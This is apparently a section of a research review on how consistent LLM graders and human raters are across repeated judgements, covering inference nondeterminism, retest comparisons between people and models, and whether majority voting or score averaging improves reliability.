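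Rounding makes written reasoning riskier than a one-word verdict, even at temperature zero. Suppose rounding can shift the gap between two scores by up to 0.01. A one-word verdict is then at risk only if the two options are nearly tied, with probabilities between 0.4975 and 0.5025 at temperature 1. If one word in 500 is that close to a tie, 45% of replies with 300 words of reasoning will contain at least one word that rounding could change.

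*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts probabilities at higher temperatures. For a one-word verdict the effect is negligible, because a shift of 0.01 in the gap moves a probability of 0.60 by only about a quarter of a percentage point. At temperature zero, the same shift leaves most verdicts unchanged but reverses the few that are nearly tied.

Another possible source of variation is the mixture-of-experts design of some large models, which sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In some versions, an expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so tokens from other people's requests can fill an expert and force the grader's token elsewhere. That could change the scores much more than rounding does. Ayyagari traces this explanation to a 2023 blog post about GPT-4, but providers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to check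 it.

Hardware also matters, because a provider may send two identical calls to different generations of chip. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that the number and type of GPUs, the batch size and the precision of the stored numbers all changed the output and accuracy of reasoning models under greedy decoding.

### What it costs to remove the variation

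Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the GPU routines batch-invariant, meaning that they add the numbers for one request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. Ordinary software produced 80 different completions and the modified software produced one, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

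The blog post *Batch-Invariant Kernels* reports that the ordinary completions first split at the 103rd token, where 992 continued one way and eight another. Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions. A grader's verdicts would vary much less, because most of the different wordings would lead to the same verdict.

According to the forum summary, the method increased running time from 26 to 42 seconds, or about 62%. Developers soon built the same idea into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, with a range of 24% to 46% across tests. That average covers two of the three attention routines LMSYS tested; the third slowed by 45% to 55%. In 50 trials per test on Qwen3-8B, ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs from the same input,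 while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and for research that others need to reproduce. At that time it worked only for models without a mixture-of-experts design and only on one or two GPUs, which ruled out many of the largest open models. A slowdown of a third, such as taking 80 minutes instead of 60 to grade 1,000 answers, is acceptable for most grading jobs. Access is a bigger obstacle, because developers can switch the mode on for open-weight models they run themselves but depend on the provider to offer it for commercial models.

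### How much inconsistency remains in practice

Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* is the most detailed study of how this affects graders. Its four graders judged answers from ten candidate models, for a total of 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. All ten runs used temperature zero and the same model versions. On MT-Bench, the graders scored each answer from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari counted how often the lead between two candidates on a question changed from one run to the next.

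| Grader | Arena-Hard verdicts that differ between two runs | AlpacaEval 2 verdicts that differ | MT-Bench leads that differ (first questions only) | Arena-Hard rankings: pairs of runs with different models in the top places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% | Top five: 36% to 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% | Top three: 51% to 62%; top five: 38% |
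| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% | Top five: 53% |

The graders differed mainly in how many items they judged inconsistently. Gemini, the main grader, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, while Haiku did so on about 0.4%. On the items where a grader's verdict changed, the rate of disagreement was similar for every grader, at 34% to 40% of pairs of runs.

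That is a high rate for a setting that should allow no variation. If every unstable comparison had produced one odd verdict in ten runs, only 20% of pairs of verdicts would have disagreed. But about half of Gemini's unstable comparisons split 7 to 3 or more evenly, so a single verdict on those items at temperature zero is not far from a coin toss.

Most of this inconsistency disappears in the overall rankings. Every grader put the same model first in all ten runs, and no candidate switched between beating the reference answers overall and losing to them. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same models every time, but its ranking was less stable lower down. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had almost equal win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (39.6% and 39.3%), and their order was reversed in four of the ten runs.

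The two Sonnet graders were noisier near the top, as the table shows. Haiku changed only about one verdict in 770, yet its top five differed in at least a third of pairs of runs. Two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place, and exactly tied in three runs, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. The stability of a ranking therefore depends on how far apart the candidates are as well as on the grader.

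Small differences in rank would be untrustworthy even with a perfectly consistent grader, because a benchmark contains only a limited sample of possible prompts. Ayyagari estimated how many of the nine pairs of neighbours in each ranking were too close to separate given that limited sample. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, six pairs were too close, with or without run-to-run variation. Including the variation made one more pair inseparable for Sonnet 4.5 and changed nothing in the other cases. A developer who wants to rank two similar models would therefore gain more from extra prompts than from deterministic software.

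Ayyagari suggests rounding, expert routing and hardware differences as possible causes of the changes but did not test them, because someone who calls a hosted model sees only its replies. All four graders ran on one Google Cloud platform, so the large gap between Haiku and Sonnet could come from how the platform served them rather than from the models themselves. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed. A larger budget might make it more consistent by letting it finish its reasoning, or less consistent by adding more words that rounding could change.

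When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to zero, GPT-4.1-mini improved much less than GPT-4o-mini. Its average minority share fell from 13.9% to 7.9%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 13.3% to 2.8%. The zero-temperature test used ten passes per question instead of 50. Judging by the per-question results at temperature 1, using fewer passes would have lowered each average by only about one point, so it explains only a small part of each drop.

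At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still changed on seven questions, with an average minority share of about 33% and a share of 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes these changes to rounding and batching. Rounding alone would be a surprising cause, because the prompt asked for a single label and the model would have to be almost exactly undecided on all seven questions. If the test also shuffled the order of the answers, a more likely cause is that the model prefers the answer in one position. Verdicts that depended entirely on the order would have an average minority share of 38% over ten passes, close to the observed 33%. A rerun with the order fixed would show whether this is the cause, and would take only a few hundred calls.

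Other graders come close to perfect consistency at temperature zero. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had 12 models judge 534 cases five times with each of three prompts. Each case had two possible verdicts, such as "harmful" and "not harmful". The lowest agreement between runs for any combination of model and prompt was 95.54%. The prompts made little difference, even though one asked for step-by-step reasoning.

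These graders had some advantages in staying consistent. The researchers chose the 12 models from an initial 37, partly for their accuracy, and a model that agrees with the human label on most cases probably has few close calls. The graders also could not switch to a third option such as "tie".

Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Biskupski and Kleber suggest that smaller models have less room for variation or respond more strongly to a low temperature. But the second suggestion can't explain differences at exactly zero, where every model should take its top-scoring word. Hosting may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o is available only as a hosted service, while the small open models can run on a researcher's own machine, where other users' requests don't change the batch size.

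### What a repeated verdict can hide

Suppose the moderator's team sends two comments to a grader that answers in one word. At temperature 1, the grader would call the first comment hateful 60% of the time and the second 99% of the time. At temperature zero, it calls both hateful on every pass, so the verdicts no longer show that it favoured that answer much less strongly for the first comment. Haiku's 0.13% is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that Haiku strongly favoured one answer on nearly every comparison, or that it only slightly favoured one answer on many of them and gave that answer every time.

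The effect can also distort totals. If a queue contains 100 comments like the first one, sampling at temperature 1 would label about 60 of them hateful, while temperature zero would label all 100. A team using the second figure to estimate how much hateful content is on its site could be badly misled. However, temperature zero may still be the better choice for decisions about individual comments. If 60 of the 100 comments really broke the rule, temperature zero would get 60 verdicts right, while sampling at temperature 1 would get only about 52 right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

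A grader that only slightly prefers one verdict may give it reliably on repeated runs but switch after a small change to the input. Yagubyan's two prompts asked for the same judgement in different words, yet the most common verdict differed between them in 5 of 20 tests. With 20 passes per prompt, some of those differences could be chance, particularly where the verdicts were almost evenly split. A team that used only one prompt at temperature zero would probably have seen steady verdicts and had no reason to suspect that the wording mattered.

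Software can make sampling repeatable without removing the variation between replies. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so the same input and seed give the same reply even at temperature 1. A research team could grade each case with ten different seeds and publish the seeds, and anyone with the same model and setup could then reproduce all ten verdicts, including any that disagree. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference altogether, on the grounds that variation is an essential part of how these models work, but it conflates repeatable inference with greedy decoding, which hides other likely replies.

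## Are models more consistent with themselves than people are?

Only a few researchers have retested people and models on the same task, or compared a model's retest result with a human figure. Models came out ahead more often than people did, but the methods often favoured one or the other. A low temperature can make a model repeat itself almost perfectly, but that doesn't show how models compare with people in ordinary use.

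### Labels for news stories and myths

Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024), in *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, had one human annotator and GPT-4o each sort 339 news stories twice into 17 topics, including sport, politics and religion. The stories were in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian. The annotator followed the same instructions both times and could not see the earlier labels. Krippendorff's alpha between the two passes was 0.80 for the annotator and 0.93 for GPT-4o.

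The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of stories for each topic, so two random labels would match only about 6% of the time. Alpha therefore implies that the person changed about 19% of the labels and GPT-4o about 6%. With 339 stories, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study compared only one annotator with one model. Among Abercrombie and colleagues' 16 annotators, the most consistent repeated 14 percentage points more labels than the least consistent, so a different annotator might have closed much of the gap or widened it.

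The instructions also gave the human annotator more ways to be inconsistent. The annotator could answer "do not know" or set a text aside as unsuitable, while GPT-4o's prompt required it to choose a topic every time. Although GPT-4o was more consistent with itself, it agreed with the two human annotators only about as well as they agreed with each other. Its alpha was 0.69 with one annotator and 0.75 with the other, and the annotators' alpha with each other was 0.73.

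The gap was much wider on a task that left more room for interpretation. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided English translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Shvets had devised the seven labels, which include "exchange", "negotiation" and "return", but they had no written definitions. Shvets annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each annotated every myth ten times in fresh chats.

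Kappa for Shvets's labels was 0.17 to 0.29, compared with 0.50 to 0.85 for the models' labels. Even the three model runs that differed most from one another agreed more closely than Shvets's three did, so the models' extra passes don't explain the difference.

Shvets was more consistent about where segments began, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73. In two of the myths, the labels also tended to follow much the same order on each reading but start one step earlier or later. Kappa counts the text between the earlier and later starts as disagreement, so it overstates how much the three readings differed. Other readers may not show this pattern, because the counts are small and Shvets noticed it before designing the test for it.

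Shvets calls the comparison with the models uneven because of the long waits between readings. But the paper also argues that time can't explain why the labels changed more than the boundaries, since both come from the same readings. That claim is too strong, because months of waiting could easily affect the labels more. A change of speaker or place can mark a boundary on every reading, but nothing in the text settles what the label "stabilization" means. Shvets proposes a retest after a short interval, which would show how much of the change takes months to develop.

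The paper also suggests treating unstable labels as a sign that a person, not a model, made an annotation. Data from one reader is too little evidence for such a check, which could mistake a careful person with firm rules for a model. Pizzorno, for example, repeated more than 99% of the labels on Latin phrases after weeks or months, although with help from software.

### Three answers in one sitting

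Two related studies tested people and models under more similar conditions, using short puzzles about who did what to whom. In one puzzle, they read that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. They answered each question three times, with the questions in random order, and the researchers counted how often all three answers matched. These questions have correct answers, so the results measure careful reading more than judgement.

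*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) compared 400 people with seven models, including ChatGPT-4, Llama 2 and Bard, and found that the people were more consistent. When answers could be any length, the paper's statistical estimates imply that people would give the same answer all three times on about 91% of questions, and models on 71%. With an instruction to answer in one word, the figures were closer, at 90% for people and 80% for models.

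In terms of pairwise disagreement, two passes differed about 6% of the time for people and 14% to 19% of the time for models.

Newer models did better on the same puzzles. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used the English questions and versions in 11 other languages, with 40 people per language and three models at their default temperatures. Grok-3 was more consistent than people in nine languages, with no clear difference in the other three. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent than people in six languages and less consistent only in Greek. (The paper's text gives the first figure as seven, but its detailed results show no clear difference in Dutch.) GPT-4o was less consistent than people in nine languages and more consistent only in Spanish.

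The paper reports these differences as odds ratios, which are hard to picture. If people gave three matching answers to 90% of the questions, the odds ratio for English would mean that Grok-3 did so for 96%, and the one for Turkish would mean that GPT-4o did so for 72%. The English speakers were the least consistent of the 12 groups of people, though sometimes only slightly, so a model's relative consistency depends partly on which group it is compared with.

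A model can be consistent without being accurate. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer all three times to almost every question, but it was right only 51% of the time, while people were right 98% of the time. The correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", so a model that always answered "no" would get similar results.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers ask a model to fill in a questionnaire as if it were a particular person. They can then repeat the questionnaire to test whether these simulated respondents give the same answers.

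Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item questionnaire about work. For the retest, each model answered 20 times for each of 30 profiles. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 across 31 models, with a median of 0.87, and 23 of the models matched or beat a published human figure of 0.78. This is weak evidence that models are more consistent than employees, because the study did not retest the employees in its own sample. An employee's job may also change between two surveys, while a profile stays the same.

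Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used a better human benchmark in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* and found the opposite, that respondents simulated with several common methods were less consistent than people. In one of their surveys, Americans answered 14 questions on issues such as climate policy and taxes, and most answered them again ten days later. Simulated respondents tend to follow their party's line too closely, so researchers often raise the temperature, add life stories or tell the model that real people hold mixed views. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, respondents simulated in these ways reached only 33% to 59% of the human test-retest reliability. Real changes of opinion over the ten days lower the human figure, so the gap in moment-to-moment consistency is probably even larger.

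Bang and colleagues also made their simulated respondents more consistent by raising the probability of each answer to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. When there are two possible answers, the strength they chose raises a 60% chance to 94% and lowers the chance that two passes differ from 48% to 12%. Together with lasting individual views written into each profile, this adjustment brought their own simulated respondents to 95% of the human level. When they used the same adjustment to bring ordinary profiles to the human level, the members of each party gave nearly identical answers.

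A model's self-consistency is therefore partly a choice by whoever runs it, and a comparison with people holds only for the settings used.

| Task | Wait between people's passes | People | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Not reported | 0.80 | 0.93 | Alpha |
| Roles of segments in myths | Five weeks to ten months | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.85 | Kappa |
| English comprehension, one-word answers (2023) | Minutes | 90% | 80% | Three matching answers |
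| Comprehension in 12 languages (2026) | One sitting | Baseline | Grok-3 higher in 9 languages, DeepSeek-V3 higher in 6, GPT-4o lower in 9 | Three matching answers |
| Work questionnaire | Published figure, no new retest | 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.93 | Intraclass correlation |
| Political questionnaire, common methods | Ten days | 100% | 33% to 59% | Reliability relative to people |

### Waiting and remembering

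People are often retested after weeks, while models are retested after seconds. Suppose a person and a model would each change 10% of their verdicts on an immediate repeat, but the person's standards drift, so that 18% of the person's verdicts differ after a month. A researcher who retests the person after a month and the model after a second will find the model much more consistent, even though the two would be equally consistent if both were retested immediately.

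Whether the unequal wait makes the comparison unfair depends on the question. A fixed model doesn't get tired or develop new standards between tests, which is a real advantage if a team needs next month's verdicts to match this month's. The unequal wait is misleading only if the comparison is used to measure how much randomness goes into a single judgement.

For a model, the closest equivalent to the passage of time may be a version update, when the provider replaces the model with a newly trained one. An update could change many verdicts at once, and the provider may not announce it. The comparisons above don't measure this effect. Kuzman and Ljubešić, for example, used one dated version of GPT-4o. A person who returns after two weeks still has most of the same knowledge and habits, but a provider may have trained the new version on different data and with different methods, so an update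 is in some ways more like replacing a rater than retesting the same one.

A short wait creates the opposite problem, because people may remember their answers and a fresh model call can't. In the experiment by Dentella and colleagues, each person answered 20 questions three times, and the whole task took a median of 13.4 minutes. By the earlier memory formula, people's fresh answers would be only as consistent as the models' if people had repeated about half to two thirds of their answers from memory. That seems too many, since the questions differed mainly in their names and verbs. Memory may explain part of the human lead in that study, but probably not all of it.

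### Different wording and different numbers of raters

Researchers often change how a case looks when they retest people, as in the kidney experiments, but they usually send models exactly the same prompt. Any change in presentation gives a rater another reason to change the verdict, so this difference makes models look more consistent.

In Norman and colleagues' study, even the grader that was most consistent on an unchanged prompt changed many of its verdicts when the two answers were swapped. The comprehension studies largely avoid this problem because people and models saw the same wording on every pass. Bang and colleagues addressed it by adding a retest with reworded questions.

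Retesting one person also measures something different from retesting a population. If one annotator labels 339 stories twice, the result measures how steady that annotator is. An intraclass correlation from hundreds of people who fill in a questionnaire twice measures whether the differences between them persist, so it rises if the group has a wider range of opinions, even if nobody answers more steadily. The same issue applies to the simulated respondents, since their figure depends on how differently the model answers for different profiles as well as on how closely it repeats itself. Group totals reveal even less about self-consistency, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out.

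Moskvina and colleagues ran each model 40 times per language and treated every run as an artificial participant, to match the 40 people. Those runs measure one model precisely, but they aren't a population of models, so they can't show how much consistency varies from model to model in the way that the 40 people show how much it varies from person to person. Because the study compares 480 people with three models, it supports general claims about people much better than general claims about models.

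The answer also depends on whether models are compared with the average person or the best one. A developer can test several models and use the most consistent, and could select human raters the same way. None of the seven models in the 2023 comprehension study answered every question correctly on every pass, but 51 of the 400 people did, so those 51 were also perfectly consistent.

### Why similar percentages don't show parity

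In studies of moral choices, people depart from their usual or earlier verdict roughly 10% to 18% of the time. Yagubyan's two model graders departed from their most common verdict in 13.6% of runs. The similarity between these figures doesn't show that people and models are about equally consistent.

The figures don't all measure the same thing. Some of the human figures are the share of verdicts in the minority over as many as 20 passes, while others are the share that changed between two passes. The graders' 13.6% becomes about 18% by the two-pass measure.

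The choice of cases matters even more. In the larger kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs of patients but no more than 1% of the time on the three easy ones. The average over all six pairs is about 7%, but with a different mix of easy and controversial pairs, the same participants could have averaged almost anything between 1% and 14%. Yagubyan likewise chose answers that were hard to separate.

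Two raters who are not equally steady can still depart from their usual verdicts equally often if the less steady one judges clearer cases. In the formula used for the kidney choices, a person picks the higher-scoring patient 87% of the time when the patients' scores differ by 1.9. A rater with twice as much random variation would also reach 87% if the scores differed by 3.8. Both would depart from their usual verdict 13% of the time.

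The conditions differed too. People made their choices over two weeks and could not call the patients equal, while the graders finished all their passes without that wait and could return "tie". The graders also ran at a temperature of 1. Both graders were more consistent at zero, so their apparent parity with people depended on the temperature setting.

### A matched experiment

To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same cases to many people and several models and retest both in the same way. The cases should range from obvious to borderline and should require judgement, such as deciding whether a comment is hateful under a written rule. The people and models should get the same instructions and the same choice of verdicts, including any option to answer "can't decide".

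Four passes would be enough to separate the main influences:

| Pass | Timing | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First day | Original |
| 2 | Later the same day, after many other cases | Original |
| 3 | Two weeks later | Original |
| 4 | Later that day, after many other cases | Reworded |

Differences between passes 1 and 2 would mostly reflect momentary randomness, though people who remembered their first answers would change fewer of them. If passes 1 and 3 differed more often than passes 1 and 2, something would have changed over the two weeks or people would have forgotten their earlier answers. If passes 3 and 4 differed more often than passes 1 and 2, the wording would be the likely cause. Some raters should see the reworded cases earlier in the sequence, so that an effect of practice isn't mistaken for an effect of wording.

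The models would follow the same schedule as the people. The researchers would use a fixed version of each model, run it at both its default temperature and zero, and report the two sets of results separately. They could also test the effect of memory by including the session's earlier cases and verdicts in some calls and leaving them out of others. Repeating the test after a version update would be useful to anyone who relies on a hosted model, but those results should stay out of the main comparison because people have no close equivalent to an update.

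Pairwise disagreement would be the best measure for both people and models. Running a model 50 times is easy, but people and models should all make four passes so that measures that depend on the number of passes are comparable too. Each model should count as one rater, however often it runs. The researchers should also publish each person's results, because the most consistent people may be more consistent than most of the models even if the average person is not.

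## Does a majority vote over repeated verdicts help?

Developers often run a model grader several times on the same case and keep the most common verdict. Voting usually makes the final verdict more repeatable, but it improves accuracy only on cases where the grader's usual answer is right.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and a grader gives its modal verdict with probability p on each independent pass. With an odd number k of passes, the vote returns the modal verdict if more than half of the passes do. The binomial formula adds up all the ways this can happen:

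probability = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for i from (k + 1)/2 to k

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k passes give that verdict. Suppose a grader calls the comment about the holiday-home town hateful on 60% of passes. In a three-pass vote, the probability that all three verdicts are "hateful" is 0.6³, or 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority verdict is therefore "hateful" 65% of the time, not much more often than a single pass.

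| Chance of a given verdict on one pass | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 84% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 68% | 75% | 93% |
| 0.55 | 57% | 59% | 63% | 76% |
| 0.40 | 35% | 32% | 25% | 7% |

Close cases need far more passes than clear ones. To return the modal verdict 95% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 passes if each pass returns that verdict with probability p = 0.6, and about 270 if p = 0.55. Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of passes needed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that with two possible answers, no sampling rule can avoid this kind of growth.

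A second pass alone does not improve a vote. If the team breaks ties at random, the modal verdict wins with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as with a single pass.

The last row of the table shows that voting can make the verdict less accurate. If the comment does not break the rule, the grader is right on only 40% of single passes, a vote of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 51 is right 7% of the time. Voting recovers the grader's most common answer, whether or not it is correct, and a team that sees the same wrong verdict every time may trust it more.

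Most sets of cases contain some that the grader usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. Suppose it is right on 90% of passes for seven cases in ten and on 40% of passes for the other three. A single pass is then 75% accurate. A majority vote over three or five passes raises accuracy to 79%, but it drops back to 77% with eleven passes and to 72% with 51. As more passes are added, accuracy approaches 70%, the share of cases the grader usually gets right. In this example, the first few extra passes mostly correct occasional errors on the easy cases. Once few of those errors are left, further passes mostly remove verdicts on the hard cases that were right by chance.

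Voting is also unnecessary for finding the most common verdict of a grader that answers in one word, because a single pass at temperature 0 gives the same result as a large vote at temperature 1. The two methods can give different verdicts if the grader reasons first.

### How many votes real graders needed

Yagubyan used the 50 comparisons per question to test how often a majority vote over fewer comparisons would match the majority verdict of all 50. A single comparison matched 86.6% of the time on average. Three comparisons were enough to reach about 90%, 11 to reach 95%, and 20 to reach about 97%.

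If every question had been equally unstable, three passes would already have reached 95%, by the formula above with p = 0.866. The real vote needed eleven because most of the dissenting verdicts came from a minority of questions. On the 14 steadier questions, one pass matched at least 90% of the time and three matched at least 95%. On the 15 less steady ones, a 90% match took 15 passes and a 95% match took more than 50. (The paper's abstract ties the figure of 15 to the 95% target, but the detailed results give it for 90%.)

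The test compares each vote with the grader's own majority verdict, so the curve measures how quickly a vote settles, not how often it is right. A grader that chose the worse answer on all 50 passes would have no mismatches. Yagubyan nevertheless calls mismatches incorrect outcomes, and estimates that a benchmark of 100 questions judged once would contain about 14 of them.

When the grader's verdicts on a question split almost evenly, a new set of 50 passes could easily have a different majority, so the curve somewhat overstates reliability on such questions.

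Yagubyan shuffled the answers, which could help a majority vote because a preference for the first position then favors different answers in different passes, and much of its effect cancels out. A team that keeps the order fixed might need fewer passes for a stable verdict, but the verdict could be stable because of the position preference.

Researchers need labels from outside the grader to find out whether voting improves accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead graders. They sampled each grader repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. The smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five votes got about eight more comparisons right than one vote did.

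Yang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the correlation between errors on repeated passes, which is 0 if passes err independently across the set and 1 if they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases. This correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax graders. If a grader is right half of the time and its errors have a correlation of 0.95, two passes give different verdicts on only 2.5% of cases. Such a grader has high test-retest reliability, so a majority vote can correct very few of its errors.

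The correlation can be this high even if every pass is a fresh random draw, because the grader is almost certain to be right on some cases and almost certain to be wrong on others. When Yang and colleagues allowed for this variation between cases, they predicted the accuracy of every vote by a single model to within two percentage points. Predictions based on the same chance of being right for every case were typically off by 8 to 9 points.

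*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) found a small benefit from voting over three rounds of judgement, but no further benefit from more. Its grader decided whether a computer's transcript of speech meant the same as the correct one. The verdicts' correlation with human scores rose from 0.854 with one round to 0.863 with three, then was lower with five and seven. The mixed set of cases above shows the same pattern, though differences this small could also be chance.

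### Averaging scores

Averaging works better for scores than voting does for close verdicts, because every score contributes to the result even when it is not the most common one. If the errors on different passes are independent, averaging k of them divides the error variance by k and leaves the differences between cases unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into a gain in reliability:

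reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single pass, measured as an intraclass correlation. It was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini's scores in Yagubyan's study. With five passes, the formula gives 2.875 / 3.3, or 0.87. Two passes would give 0.73 and ten would give 0.93, so most of the gain comes from the first few passes. For the spacecraft trajectories, the same formula takes the 0.748 for one pass and gives the 0.937 for the average of five.

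Averaging repeated scores makes it easier to tell which of two answers a grader prefers, meaning which would get the higher average score over many runs. At the typical gap between answers in that study, one score per answer would identify the preferred answer 59% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for GPT-4.1-mini. Averaging five scores per answer would raise those chances to about 69% and 83%.

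Like voting, averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias. If a grader always gives long answers an extra point, the formula counts that point as a real difference between the cases.

A team with access to a model's word probabilities can calculate an average score without repeated passes. Suppose a grader gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score, or mode, is 7 for both, so the answers tie. The means are 7.4 and 6.2, so A ranks higher.

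*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode and the mean of the judgment distribution, using four models and two collections of answer pairs with human labels. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.2% and 79.3%.

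Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean picked the better answer on 72% of those pairs, which adds 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4. The same calculation accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points. The mean therefore helped mainly by preserving slight preferences, and it did little to correct cases where the mode had picked the worse answer.

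Written reasoning removed much of this advantage. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the standard deviation of its scores on RewardBench fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so the mean and the mode were usually close. Across the four models, removing the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. This result applies to scoring answers one at a time; when smaller models chose directly between two answers, an explanation often helped a great deal.

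The probabilities after a single explanation also don't reflect the inconsistency that arises when the reasoning varies between passes. Averaging the scores from repeated passes would include it, but Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation for each judgement, so their results don't show how much this would help.

The mean of repeated yes-or-no verdicts is the share of "yes" answers. A team that reports only the majority verdict discards this share, which can be informative.

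### Asking the same person twice

People can also improve an estimate by averaging their own repeated answers. Psychologists call this the crowd within, after the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's estimates is more accurate than most of the individual ones. Most of this research concerns numbers with a known correct value, so it is closer to averaging scores than to voting on labels.

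Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan registered in advance:

| Study | Second guess | People | Mean squared error, first guess | Mean squared error, average of both | Reduction |
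|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | Immediate | 255 | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | After three weeks | 173 | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediate | 471 | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | After three weeks | 140 | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging the first and second guesses reduced error in all four groups, even though second guesses were less accurate than first guesses. The gain was small. In the replication's immediate group, root mean squared error fell from about 24 percentage points to 23.

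Waiting before the second guess might help because it gives people time to forget their first guess and draw on other knowledge. The evidence is mixed. In the original study, the delay significantly increased the improvement over the first guess but not over the second. In the replication, it significantly increased the improvement over the second guess but not over the first.

Averaging two guesses helps most when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing. Suppose an event happened in 1750. Someone who guesses 1770 and then 1790 averages 1780, which is 30 years off and no better, on average, than picking one guess at random. If the second guess is 1720 instead, the average is 1745, which is only 5 years off. People who rely on the same mistaken belief both times usually miss on the same side.

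Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make bracketing more common. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Half later simply estimated the dates again. The researchers showed the other half their first estimates and told them to assume these were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether they were too high or too low, and then give a new date.

| Averaged with the first estimate | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth | Gain in accuracy |
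|---|---|---|
| A plain second estimate | 7.9% | 0.3 percentage points |
| A deliberately reconsidered estimate | 13.6% | 4.1 percentage points |
| Another person's estimate | 17.6% | 7.1 percentage points |

Reconsidering an answer reduced error more than half as much as asking someone else did, while simply answering again barely reduced it. These are median reductions across the questions, so they can't be compared directly with the reductions in squared error above, which give large mistakes much more weight.

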